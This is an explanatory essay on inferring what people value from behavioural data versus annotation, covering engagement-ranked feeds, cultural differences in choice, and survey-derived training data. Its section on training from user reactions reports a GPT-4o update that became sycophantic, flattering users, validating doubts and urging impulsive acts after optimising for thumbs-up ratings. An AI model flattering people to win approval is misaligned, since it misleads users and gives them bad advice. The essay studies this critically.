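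### Tweets people engage with and tweets they want

Even a platform that could predict engagement perfectly would still need to know whether people approve of what they engage with, and the best evidence comes from asking them about their own feeds. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 806 American Twitter users about theirs in February 2023. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by how likely a user was to reply, share, linger for two minutes and so on. For each participant, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. They mixed the two sets and asked about each tweet, including whether the participant wanted to see tweets like it.

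Participants liked the algorithm's choices slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked its choices of political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than without it, so engagement and endorsement diverged for politics.

The gap is small. If ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.18 standard deviations would mean that people preferred a random political tweet from the recent set to one of the algorithm's about 55% of the time. The algorithm had a bigger effect on tone, as its political tweets expressed more anger by 0.75 standard deviations. Its tweets also left participants feeling worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations. An AI system that learned from this engagement how people like to discuss politics would overestimate how much anger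 they want.

Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that each participant most wanted to see. These tweets were less angry and less partisan, mainly because participants had rejected tweets from the other side and tweets that attacked their own side. The share of tweets attacking their opponents was about the same as in the algorithm's feed. Participants had very few tweets to choose from, and the algorithm had picked about half of them, so people might welcome polite tweets from opponents if there were more of them.

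### Users who wish a platform did not exist

In the Twitter study, people may have engaged with tweets impulsively. Behaviour can also mislead when people act deliberately. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) ran experiments asking more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Real money was at stake, which gave the students a reason to answer honestly.

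Students first said how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their own account while everyone else kept using theirs. They then said whether they would pay, or want to be paid, to have the accounts of all participating students at their university deactivated. The researchers truthfully told them that this would happen if two-thirds of the university's students signed up.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
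|---|---|---|
| Average payment users wanted for leaving alone | $59 | $47 |
| Average amount users would pay for everyone to leave, themselves included | $28 | $10 |
| Users who would be better off if everyone left | 64% | 48% |

Most of these students preferred a university without TikTok, but a record of their behaviour would show them opening it every day, which by the usual logic of revealed preference means they like having it. The first row supports that inference, but it compares using TikTok with being the only one who doesn't, and many students said they stayed because they feared missing out. Their choices weren't inconsistent or careless, but in their daily lives they never faced the choice they cared about most, so behavioural data doesn't include it.

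Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with map apps to check whether students simply enjoy the idea of getting other people off their phones. Students still placed a high value on having the map apps. The dollar amounts are rough because the participants were all students and, on average, thought the Instagram plan had only about a 45% chance of going ahead. The version published in 2025 has the same conclusion about both platforms.

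An AI system trained on engagement with such a platform would wrongly answer questions about the platform itself, such as whether a school should ban phones. It could still learn which videos students prefer once they are using the platform.

### Inferring mental states

Kleinberg et al. (2023) argue in *The Inversion Problem* that predicting behaviour is often the wrong goal. They imagine a smart pantry that restocks itself according to what its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos, and used to cope by keeping only a few small bags in the house. Because every bag gets eaten, the pantry orders bigger ones. It correctly predicts what the owner will eat, but that isn't what the owner wants.

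Kleinberg et al. propose working backwards from behaviour to the mental state behind it, as sonar does from echoes to distances. Sonar can do this because physicists know how temperature, pressure and salt affect the speed of sound in water. Kleinberg et al. want psychology to supply the equivalent knowledge for clicks, with models of self-control, habit and automatic reactions.

Their main evidence is an audit of Facebook by Amanda Agan and colleagues. Facebook's main feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower than posts by friends of the user's own race, and in India it ranked posts by friends of another religion lower. When asked, users said they valued both kinds of post equally. Facebook's friend suggestions showed no such bias, and people think harder about adding a friend than about scrolling past a post. In a laboratory experiment, time pressure also seemed to increase the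 bias. The feed seems to have learned from automatic reactions that its users did not endorse.

The difficulty is in knowing how much of a person's behaviour to put down to reflex. Suppose a user clicks on 12% of angry posts and 8% of calm ones. When she clicks by reflex, she clicks on 18% of angry posts and 4% of calm ones. The rates at which she clicks deliberately then depend on how often she is on autopilot:

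| Share of posts she sees on autopilot | Deliberate clicks on angry posts | Deliberate clicks on calm posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 8% |
| One-fifth | 10.5% | 9% |
| Half | 6% | 12% |

If we assume one-fifth, she still prefers angry posts, and if we assume half, she much prefers calm ones, even though the log is the same. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this problem of telling what a person wants from her habits and errors. Physicists solved a similar problem in sonar by measuring the speed of sound over known distances. Psychologists can't directly measure what people really want, so they compare behaviour with what people say, or with what they do when they have time to think.

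Even then, treating the slower choice as the truer one is a judgement. Milli and colleagues' participants had time to consider each tweet and still favoured their own political side. This differs from Agan and colleagues' results for race and religion, and suggests that people partly endorse their political bias.

*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to infer motives with a language model. The system describes what a person does on her computer, looks for observations that fit together, conflict or recur, and proposes a motive to explain them. It then repeats this step on the motives to find broader ones. In the paper's example, a student has a chatbot do her computer science homework, but she also asks how to get into research and has several deadlines at once. The system infers that she wants to learn but has taken on too much, and it reserves study time in her calendar.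 A system that copied her behaviour would instead do more of her homework.

In 174 ratings on a scale from −3 to 3, the inferred motives scored higher than an existing method for depth (1.17 against −0.37) but lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72). The researchers then observed 12 people for at least four days each and proposed actions an AI agent could take for them. Participants rated the actions based on motives as better at meeting their underlying needs and just as immediately useful.

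This is an encouraging result for a personal assistant, but the study was small, and ratings are a weak test of whether a motive is real. People can accept a plausible but wrong explanation of their own behaviour. Lai and colleagues' participants, for example, wrongly thought urgency decided which emails they would delegate. The system also relies on assumptions built into the language model about why people do things, rather than on the tested psychological model that Kleinberg et al. call for.

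Kleinberg et al. apply the same argument to experts. Studies suggest that radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the start. An algorithm trained on their diagnoses also learns from the ones they made while tired, but hospitals want the radiologist's considered opinion. An annotator rating her hundredth chatbot reply of the day is probably tired too. The advantage of annotation is that a developer can give her a break or ask her again the next day.

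### Training on users' reactions

Companies that run chatbots can also train them directly on how users react. In an early example from the Chinese search company Baidu, *The Real, the Better* (Jiang, Yan and colleagues, 2024) used about 100,000 answers that a language model had written for the company's search page, along with the number of views, clicks, likes and dislikes each received.

Few searches are worded identically, so Baidu rarely had two answers to the same question to compare, as ordinary RLHF requires. Its researchers instead trained two models against each other. The first received a question and a description of a reaction, such as many likes, and wrote an answer to match. The second classified combinations of question, answer and reaction as coming from the real logs or not. The first model was rewarded when the second classified its answer as real. Once the first model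 could write answers to suit any reaction, Baidu could request the kind that users like best.

This removes annotation from only one stage of training. The starting model had already been fine-tuned on millions of examples, and trained annotators judged the results, partly on whether answers contained mistakes. Likes are poor evidence of accuracy, since someone who looks up a question usually doesn't know the answer.

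A year later, OpenAI had to withdraw an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

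Before launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But its standard evaluations, none of which measured sycophancy, looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the model. Two days after completing the release, after monitoring usage and feedback, the company decided that something was wrong. It began restoring the old version the next day.

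GPT-4o's sycophancy can't be blamed on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone. OpenAI changed several things at once, including the model's use of memory, and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the problem. It also described the ratings as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong. But a thumbs-up can mean either that an answer was good or that it was pleasant to read. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A user who gets bad advice may not find out for months, and by then she is unlikely to go back and change her rating.

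Written reactions can be more informative than buttons. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a user who asks ChatGPT for comments on a draft. ChatGPT rewrites the whole draft, and she replies that she would rather refine her own version because the new one is "too pretentious". Her reply is a behavioural trace, because she wrote it to get a better draft, but it also includes her reason. A thumbs-down would have left the developer to guess whether she disliked the tone, the length or the facts. Replies like hers would probably do less to prevent sycophancy, though, because people have little reason to complain about an answer that agrees with them.

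### When a system shapes its own evidence

A platform that learns from behaviour also influences that behaviour. Suppose a user is equally interested in politics and cooking and clicks on 10% of posts about either. By chance, six of her first ten clicks are on politics and four are on cooking. If the platform now shows her topics in proportion to her clicks, the next 1,000 posts will include 600 about politics and 400 about cooking. She will click on about 60 of the politics posts and 40 of the cooking posts. This looks like much stronger evidence that she prefers politics than the first ten clicks did, but she clicked on more politics posts only because the platform showed her more of them.

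The platform can easily correct this version by dividing clicks by views, which shows that she clicks on 10% of the items she sees on each topic. The correction fails if the platform shows her only the topic with the most clicks. She will then have 106 clicks on politics and four on cooking, and the platform will have no new data on her interest in cooking.

Clicks and watch time depend partly on what a platform chooses to show. Showing people some posts at random solves this problem, but some of those will be posts they don't want. The watch-time data that Jung and An used came partly from videos that a platform had inserted into people's feeds at random. Their news-click data included no randomly shown articles, so a model trained on it may have learned what the news site chose to show.

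Sampling posts at random does not remove the system's influence if the system has already changed the people or the posts. Milli and colleagues point out that users tend to follow accounts the algorithm has shown them, so even a feed of recent tweets from those accounts partly reflects the algorithm's past choices. Writers may also learn to produce whatever the algorithm promotes. In both cases, even a perfect measurement of users' current preferences would still reflect the platform's own influence.

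It is less clear that algorithms change what people believe. Milli and colleagues cite Facebook and Instagram experiments by Andrew Guess and colleagues, which found that the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on users' hostility to political opponents after up to three months. Those experiments could not detect changes that affect everyone at once, such as a shift in what people post.

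Chatbots have another version of the loop, in which the mix of users changes. Suppose a chatbot starts to flatter people, and 500 of its users enjoy this and 500 don't. If a fifth of those who dislike it leave each month, 256 of them remain after three months, and the share of users who enjoy flattery has risen from 50% to 66%. Flattery will appear more popular in the thumbs-up data, although nobody has changed their mind. Randomly varying the replies won't reveal the mistake, because the users who left won't receive them. The company would have to find those users and ask why they left.

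## Cultural bias in traces and in annotation

When users leave a chatbot because they dislike flattery, its logs stop recording what they want. Annotation leaves people out from the start, because it includes only those a developer recruits. In both cases, a model learns more from some groups than from others. Another bias in traces is harder to notice. The same act can be good evidence of a value in one culture and no evidence of it in another.

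### Annotators and the models they trained

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models, some trained only on internet text and others also trained on human feedback. The table gives representativeness scores for one OpenAI model of each kind, where 1 would be a perfect match with the group.

| Group of Americans | Text only (davinci) | With human feedback (text-davinci-003) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
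| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

All the scores fell, partly because the later model put nearly all its probability on a single answer. The change in how the groups ranked is better evidence about annotators. The text-only model matched the poor better than the rich, and liberals about as well as the very conservative. The model with feedback matched the rich better than the poor, and liberals better than conservatives. These differences are modest, since a gap of 0.06 is less than a fifth of the distance between adjacent answers on a four-option question.

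The groups that the models moved towards after feedback training resemble the annotators described in OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, an early series of models trained on human feedback. Most of these annotators were young, college-educated, and white or Southeast Asian. Santurkar and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove the annotators caused the shift, because OpenAI has not published the data behind its commercial models. A model from AI21 Labs that was also trained on human feedback showed no such shift, so this training does not always move a model towards the same groups.

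Every model did badly at matching people over 65, widowed people and those who often attend religious services. OpenAI's annotators included almost nobody over 65, but the models trained only on internet text had the same weakness. Internet text is itself a kind of behavioural trace, since most people who write online do so for their own reasons. Traces and annotation therefore had much the same gap for these groups.

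### Newer models in other countries

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* compares models' answers with public opinion in 66 countries on 144 questions from the World Values Survey, which covers topics such as religion, family and politics. GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.86. DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model from a Chinese company, scored 0.90 for the United States but only 0.79 for Egypt and Myanmar. The worldwide average answer to each question was closer to most countries' opinions than DeepSeek-R1's answers were.

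China was among the six countries that DeepSeek-R1 matched worst, and the model's pattern across countries resembled GPT-4's. DeepSeek's annotators were probably mostly Chinese, and if so, their nationality did not determine the result. The researchers suspect that the large amount of English and Spanish text online is responsible.

The models could match Chinese opinion more closely than they did by default. DeepSeek-R1's score for China rose from 0.82 to 0.85 when the researchers asked the questions in Chinese, and to 0.88 when they also told it to answer as a Chinese person. Across ten countries, using the local language improved the match in over 82% of 240 tests.

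A model can speak a language well and still give answers typical of another country. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, asked nine models to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and to write their replies. In Portuguese, all nine models' answers were closer to American values than to those of Portuguese-speaking countries, and in English they were closer to American values than to those of other English-speaking countries. Only one model had an American bias in Danish, and none did in Dutch. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that text in a language spoken mainly in one country is more culturally uniform. They tested only four European languages, and the models were fairly small or old.

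Neither study separates the effect of annotators from that of training text. The skew in models is well documented, but it is unclear how much hiring different annotators would reduce it.

### People who leave no record

Behavioural traces also leave people out. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimated that 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025. About 94% of people in high-income countries used the internet, compared with 23% in low-income countries. Many people who are online leave few traces. When the Pew Research Center studied American Twitter users in 2019, the most active 10% had written 80% of the tweets. Some datasets also exclude most of the world by design. *ALPHA*, for example, used only American audiences.

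It is tempting to think that millions of records make up for this. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng showed in 2018 why they don't. If a dataset records $n$ people out of a population of $N$, the difference between the average answer in the dataset and the true average is exactly

$$\rho \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation, across the whole population, between a person's answer and whether they are in the dataset, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the answers. Random sampling works because it keeps $\rho$ tiny, typically around 0.00006 in a population of 250 million.

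Suppose a platform has records of 2.5 million out of 250 million adults, and half of all adults support a tax. Supporters are slightly more likely to use the platform, so it records 1.05% of them and 0.95% of opponents. The correlation $\rho$ is then 0.005, the square root is about 9.95, and $\sigma$ is 0.5. The error is therefore 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points, so the platform's data shows 52.5% support. A random sample of about 400 people would typically have an error of the same size, because its standard error is 0.5/√400.

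More data of the same kind does not help. If the platform grows tenfold and records 10.5% of supporters and 9.5% of opponents, its estimate is still 52.5%. Someone who treated the original 2.5 million records as a random sample would be very confident in the wrong answer, because they would report a margin of error of only 0.06 points.

*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Valerie Bradley, Shiro Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) examines a survey that recruited people through Facebook and collected about 250,000 responses a week. In May 2021, the survey overestimated the share of American adults with at least one dose of a Covid vaccine by 17 percentage points. An Axios-Ipsos poll of about 1,000 people was much more accurate. At one point, the Facebook survey's 250,000 responses gave an estimate no more accurate than a random sample of 10 people would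 have given.

These were survey answers, not traces, so the same problem can make either kind of data unreliable. Bradley and colleagues could measure the error only because the government counted vaccinations, and there is no official count of how many people value tradition.

### Choosing a pen in California and Mumbai

Even if a platform recorded everyone's choices, researchers would still need to know what those choices mean. The noisy-choice model assumes that people tend to choose what they like best. Savani, Markus and Conner (2008) tested whether this is equally true of middle-class students in India and the United States in *Let Your Preference Be Your Guide?*.

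In one experiment, 49 students in northern California and 60 in Mumbai rated five black gel pens on six scales and then picked one to keep. Eighty-four percent of the Americans took the pen they had rated highest, compared with 62% of the Indians. In another, 30 students from each country made hypothetical choices among everyday items such as cups, shirts and umbrellas. The Americans chose the item they had rated highest 73% of the time and the Indians 63%.

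The Indian students did have clear preferences, since their ratings varied more from pen to pen than the Americans' did. They also don't seem to have left the best pen for someone else out of politeness, because in a follow-up with 102 Indian students, a pen's estimated price did not affect whether they chose it.

Savani and colleagues argue that Americans learn to express themselves through their choices, while Indians learn that a good choice also takes other people's expectations into account. In a further experiment, the experimenter replaced the pens that some students had chosen. Americans who were given a different pen liked it less than Americans who kept the one they had chosen, but the replacement made no difference to how much Indians liked their pens.

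An observer who ignored such a difference would misjudge how strongly people feel. Suppose each student has one favourite pen and likes the other four equally. Under the noisy-choice model, the reliability $b$ times the gap in utility is ln(4 × 0.84/0.16), about 3.0, for the Americans and ln(4 × 0.62/0.38), about 1.9, for the Indians. An observer who assumes the same $b$ for both groups will conclude that the Indians' preferences are almost 40% weaker than the Americans', although their ratings suggest otherwise.

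The true size of the difference is very uncertain. With so few students, the 95% confidence interval for the 22-point gap in the pen experiment is roughly 6 to 38 points, and later studies have had mixed results:

- *Do You Always Choose What You Like?* (2017) repeated the experiment on everyday items with 51 people in Japan and 42 students in New York. The Japanese participants' choices followed their ratings less closely. But when simple drawings of faces appeared on the screen between choices, the gap disappeared because the Japanese participants became more consistent.
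- Savani, Wadhwa and colleagues (2015), in *When Norms Loom Larger Than the Self*, tried drawings of eyes with 53 students at Stanford and 59 in Bangalore. The eyes made the Indians less consistent and had no clear effect on the Americans. Without the eyes, the two groups did not differ significantly, so the original gap did not reappear.
- *In what ways do accessible attitudes ease decision making?* (2023) covers 25 studies with 6,162 participants. It examined a related question, whether people's choices match their attitudes more closely after they rehearse those attitudes, and found no robust role for culture.
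- FORRT's *What Counts as a Choice?*, an online record of replications, covers a 2010 study by Savani and others on whether Indians are less likely than Americans to see actions as choices. It lists one failed replication, one mixed and one successful.

Cultures may well differ in how closely choices follow preferences, but 84% and 62% are not reliable estimates for whole countries. The drawings had opposite effects in Japan and India, which suggests that no single correction would work for every culture that puts the group first. People within a country may differ too. According to *Social Class Differences in Consumer Choices* (2016), working-class people are more sensitive to other people's choices than middle-class people are.

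### Who buys the green shampoo

Similar differences appear when the preference is closer to a value. *Cultural Variability in the Link Between Environmental Concern and Support* (Eom, Kim and Sherman, 2016) used World Values Survey data on 57,268 people in 47 countries. Respondents rated how serious environmental problems were and said whether they would give up income or pay more tax to prevent pollution. The correlation between concern and willingness to pay within each country averaged 0.16 and ranged from 0.05 to 0.40, with the highest figure in the United States. Psychologists who study only Americans may therefore overestimate how well concern predicts action in other countries.

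The correlation was stronger in more individualistic countries, even after Eom and colleagues controlled for national income and other differences. Average concern had no significant relationship with individualism, so it doesn't explain the stronger correlation. People in individualistic countries were less willing to pay on average.

Willingness to pay is still self-reported. The second part of the study came a little closer to behaviour by asking 149 European American and 102 Japanese students to imagine shopping. In six of the choices, one product, such as a biodegradable shampoo, was better for the environment but cost slightly more. The table shows how often students chose the greener product. "Low" and "high" mean one standard deviation below and above the average.

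| Students | European American | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Low environmental concern | 33% | 29% |
| High environmental concern | 60% | 30% |
| Low estimate of how many people act green | 48% | 22% |
| High estimate of how many people act green | 46% | 38% |

Suppose an observer thinks a student is equally likely to have low or high environmental concern, then sees her choose the green shampoo. He should be about 65% confident that her concern is high if she is European American, but only 51% confident if she is Japanese. He learns almost nothing about the Japanese student's concern from her choice, but he does learn something about how common she thinks green behaviour is.

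The students were spending imaginary money, so real purchases might follow a different pattern. Still, *Environmental concern has a weaker association with pro-environmental behavior in some societies* (2017) reports the general finding stated in its title. A developer who calibrated a model on American shoppers and applied it in Japan could mistake conformity for concern. Developers could also misread motives within one country, for example if the White and Latino players in the onion game shared for different reasons.

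### When people can't act, or don't dare

People may behave differently only because they have different options. For example, some people may fly less because they can't afford to. Laws affect who can marry or buy alcohol, and local shops affect what people eat. Landry (2018) cites a survey of over 40 countries in which 96% of people expressed concern about the environment, but only 65% of those concerned said they were willing to act. Landry also cites research suggesting that concern may lead to less action among disadvantaged groups.

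When people have little opportunity to act on a value, their not doing so is weak evidence that they lack it. Suppose 60% of people in a city and 60% in a mountain region want to attend a religious service every week, but 90% of the city's residents live near enough to one and only 30% of the mountain residents do. Attendance will be 54% in the city and 18% in the mountains, which makes the city look three times as devout. The chance that someone who doesn't attend would like to is only 13% in the city. In the mountains it is 51%, not much lower than the 60% for the whole region.

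An observer who knows what share of people live near a service can divide the attendance rate by that share and get 60% in both places. But this works only if access is unrelated to devotion, and the two are often related because congregations build where believers live, just as shops stock what local people buy.

Social penalties are harder to correct for, because they can make people do things they disagree with. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, which means misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure.

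Ten villagers might all privately dislike a dress code. One of them will break it alone. Two will break it if at least two others already have, and the remaining seven need three, four and so on up to nine others. The first villager breaks the code, nobody follows, and a record of their behaviour shows 90% compliance. If one of the two becomes slightly bolder and needs only one other person, she will join the first. Two people have then broken the code, which is enough for a third to join, and the rest follow one by one. Compliance falls from 90% to zero, although nobody has changed their mind about the code. Kuran used similar reasoning to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone.

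*Misperceived Social Norms* (Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) found that most of the young married men in its Saudi Arabian survey privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men agreed. Telling some of them the true figure made them more likely to sign their wives up for a job-matching service. Employment records alone would have suggested that these men opposed women working.

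Preference falsification is a problem for annotation too, since someone who is afraid of her neighbours or the police may also lie to a pollster. If she believes nobody is monitoring her phone, her private searches may be more honest than her survey answers. If she thinks the government can see her searches, a confidential interview may be better, and if she trusts nobody, neither source will reveal what she thinks.

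### What the remedies leave unfixed

When a group is underrepresented in behavioural data, the usual remedy is to give its members more weight, but some bias remains if the members in the data differ from the rest of the group. Suppose half of a population is under 40, but 80% of a platform's records come from that half. In the population, 70% of the younger half and 30% of the older half support a policy. The platform's younger users match their age group, but 50% of its older users support the policy. Support is 66% in the raw data. Weighting the two age groups equally lowers the estimate to 60%, but the true figure is 50%.

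Reweighting assumes that the people in the data resemble the missing members of their group. The Facebook vaccine survey was still badly wrong after its responses were weighted by age and gender. Reweighting also cannot correct for a group that is entirely missing from the data.

When a choice means different things in different cultures, researchers can fit a separate choice model for each culture. A model of Japanese shoppers would include what each person thinks others do. But to fit it, researchers would need to ask local people about their preferences as well as record their choices, so this remedy depends on annotation. They might also have to repeat the work for different settings, if something as minor as a drawing of a face can change the results. Even a perfect local model could not recover a value that has no effect on the recorded behaviour. If Japanese students who are concerned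 about the environment buy green shampoo as often as those who are not, their shampoo purchases can't show who is concerned.

Developers can also ask people from a culture to check what a model has inferred about it. A local reviewer may notice at once that most people in the mountains live too far from a service to use it, or that everybody follows the dress code out of fear. This is probably the cheapest way to catch a serious misreading. But a few reviewers can't speak for a whole country, especially if most of them are educated and live in cities. They may not know what minorities think, and may be as reluctant as anyone else to admit that people are only pretending to agree.

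### Which source is less biased

Traces are likely to be less biased than annotation when nearly everyone in a population leaves a record, people have similar options, and nobody is penalised for their choice. One city's supermarket loyalty-card data might come close to meeting these conditions for learning what residents like to cook. The data would include many older people who would never sign up to rate a chatbot's replies, so it would probably represent residents' tastes at least as well as annotations from 40 young graduates.

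Traces are likely to be more biased when a developer compares countries, rich people with poor people, or accepted views with views that are dangerous to express. Pluralistic alignment depends heavily on these comparisons. If the data doesn't separate differences in values from differences in income, law and custom, a model may wrongly learn that poor people don't care about the environment or that everyone in a repressive country agrees with the government.

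Gaps in annotation are also easier to see and fill than gaps in behavioural data. A developer can find out that none of the annotators are over 65 and hire some who are, but a platform can't record people who never use it. Combining the two sources would still leave out anyone missing from both. A villager without internet access is probably in neither the platform's logs nor the developer's pool of annotators, so someone would have to visit her and ask what she thinks.

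## What asking people still supplies, and how to combine it with behaviour

Interviewers for large social surveys already visit people like that villager. The Integrated Values Survey combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart and covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. Social scientists wrote the questions for their own purposes, but language models can now turn the answers into training data. This makes old surveys a strong alternative to behavioural data.

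### Training data from old interviews

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matched to their country's mix of sex, age and education. It keeps 41 groups of questions about how people ought to live and drops 18 about facts, faith or personal habits, such as how often someone attends religious services, because the answers don't show what an AI system should recommend.

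The researchers then gave a language model one person's demographic details and answers to one group of questions. For each group, the model wrote five triplets, each made up of a realistic request for advice, a reply the person should prefer and a reply they should like less. A second prompt was used to expand the replies. The researchers report roughly 500,000 triplets, but 2,000 people with 41 groups each and five triplets per group would give only 410,000.

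They used the triplets to train separate versions of a small Llama model for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They tested the models on 900 dilemmas, such as whether to award bonuses equally or by merit. Another language model scored the answers on nine cultural dimensions, and the researchers compared the average scores with those of managers in each country. Training reduced the average gap by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). Telling the original model which country the user came from reduced it by at most 6.3%.

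Evaluators in three countries also noticed the difference. When they judged which of two replies was more typical of their country's values, they chose the trained model's reply over the original's 72% of the time in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil. They saw only the dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most, so ordinary users would notice less of a difference. Evaluators chose the trained model over one trained on Zhang and colleagues' ratings 57% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance.

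The trained models were still much more alike than the countries are. They kept only about 18% of the variation between countries, or 30% when they were trained to imitate the preferred replies. Agarwal and colleagues also left in views that many developers would reject. If a respondent said that men have more right to a job than women, the dataset includes advice that defends this view.

Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, use survey answers without training a model. They turn each respondent's answers to a few questions about values into a short description, have a model answer new questions as that person, and average the answers for each country. Across 12 models and ten countries, this usually predicted national averages better than descriptions based on age, sex and education. It helped most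 in countries such as Ghana, whose answers models usually predict badly.

The models' answers still varied less than people's, so the researchers replaced the probability $p_k$ of each option with

$$q_k \propto p_k^{1/T}\, e^{\beta r_k}$$

where $r_k$ is the option's position on the scale. A $T$ above 1 spreads the answers out, and $\beta$ keeps the average where it was. Suppose a model gives four options 2%, 8%, 80% and 10%. With $T = 2$ and a suitable $\beta$, these become 6%, 14%, 56% and 24%, and the average answer stays at 2.98. The researchers chose $T$ for each question by comparing the models with people on all the other questions.

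### Predicting one person's other answers

An earlier study tried to predict individuals instead of countries. Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, turned the survey answers of 93,000 people into statements such as "I don't believe in life after death". A model read up to 200 of one person's statements and then picked which others she would agree with. These are the results when the options were only broadly different, such as being satisfied or dissatisfied with life:

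| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 45% |
| GPT-4o with no information about the person | 55% |
| GPT-4o with demographic details only | 60% |
| GPT-4o with 50 statements | 61% |
| GPT-4o with 200 statements | 63% |
| Most common answer worldwide | 65% |
| Majority answer of the most similar respondents | 74% |
| Small model trained on other respondents | 75% |

Even with 200 statements, GPT-4o did slightly worse than always guessing the world's most common answer. It is a 2024 model, and current ones may well do better. The simple method in the second-to-last row shows that most of the available information was in the patterns of which answers tend to go together in other people. Knowing those patterns made 200 statements far more useful, much as thousands of other raters make ten ratings informative in Community Notes.

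### Answers that fit together

Language models have read a great deal about which opinions go together. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, use this to fill in a group's answers without asking anyone. Their method starts with a list of survey questions and random answers for, say, Turkey. It then changes the answers one at a time, looking for the set that maximises

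$$\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid \text{question } i \text{ and all the other answers})$$

where $P$ is the probability that a model without chat training gives to answer $y_i$. If the other answers describe a religious public, for instance, the search will favour a religious answer to the next question. It occasionally accepts a worse set early on, to avoid getting stuck, and starts again from several random points. A chat model finally reads the best set as examples and answers new questions for the group.

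These inferred examples worked about as well as examples from the survey itself. On international survey questions, the chat model gave the group's most common answer 71.7% of the time with inferred examples and 71.2% with survey examples. On American surveys, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%. When the researchers altered the examples to fit together less well, while keeping the same number correct, accuracy fell by about eight points on both sets of surveys.

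Getting usable labels without asking people or recording what they do would make both annotation and behavioural traces seem less necessary, but this method can only recover what a model absorbed from text. Its answers can be consistent with each other and still reflect a stereotype. The method brought no significant gain for Nigeria or Russia, and results for Brazil got worse. The survey tests also count only each group's most common answer as correct, so they can't show whether a model captures disagreement within a country.

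### The price of a label

At the rate in *CultureSynth*, $0.57 to $1.71 per example, paying native speakers to write 410,000 examples would cost about $230,000 to $700,000. That fits Lambert's estimate of hundreds of thousands of dollars for a serious collection. Agarwal and colleagues avoided most of this expense by using interviews that others had already paid for and paying human evaluators only for the final test, at $8 an hour.

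Researchers who can pay participants still cannot always recruit enough of them. Agarwal and colleagues could not run their test in Malaysia or Zimbabwe because Prolific, the crowd-working site they used, had too few people there. In five larger countries, the polling company YouGov supplied Zhang and colleagues with nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people, who each responded to 20 prompts.

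A platform already stores its users' clicks, so another million records cost it very little. Outsiders have to work with what the platform releases, such as the audience totals in Meta's ad library. Interpreting traces is getting cheaper, at least for text. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) cites research by Staab and colleagues in which language models inferred sensitive personal attributes from ordinary writing almost as well as people did, at a fraction of the cost. Staab and colleagues also warn that this makes large-scale privacy violations possible. A developer still has to pay for a survey to find out whether the inferences are right.

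### Ratings without an opinion

Asking people works only if they have an opinion to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of the ratings behind RLHF are non-attitudes, answers from people with no real opinion. One PRISM participant rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another dataset, of harmfulness ratings, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to much the same request worded differently.

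Other inconsistent ratings still contain some information. A participant gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. She may have seen the answer as balanced the first time and evasive the second, and both views are reasonable.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a PRISM participant scored the same content differently by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. The 44 cases don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. When the content involved values, most of the inconsistencies were constructed preferences, which is mildly reassuring for pluralistic alignment.

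The effect on harm ratings is more worrying. The less consistent half of the annotators rated requests about 13 points less harmful than the other half, and excluding the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards permissiveness, but careless ratings might also drift towards the middle of the scale, which would look permissive if most of the requests were harmful. Nobody knows yet whether excluding these annotators would produce a better model.

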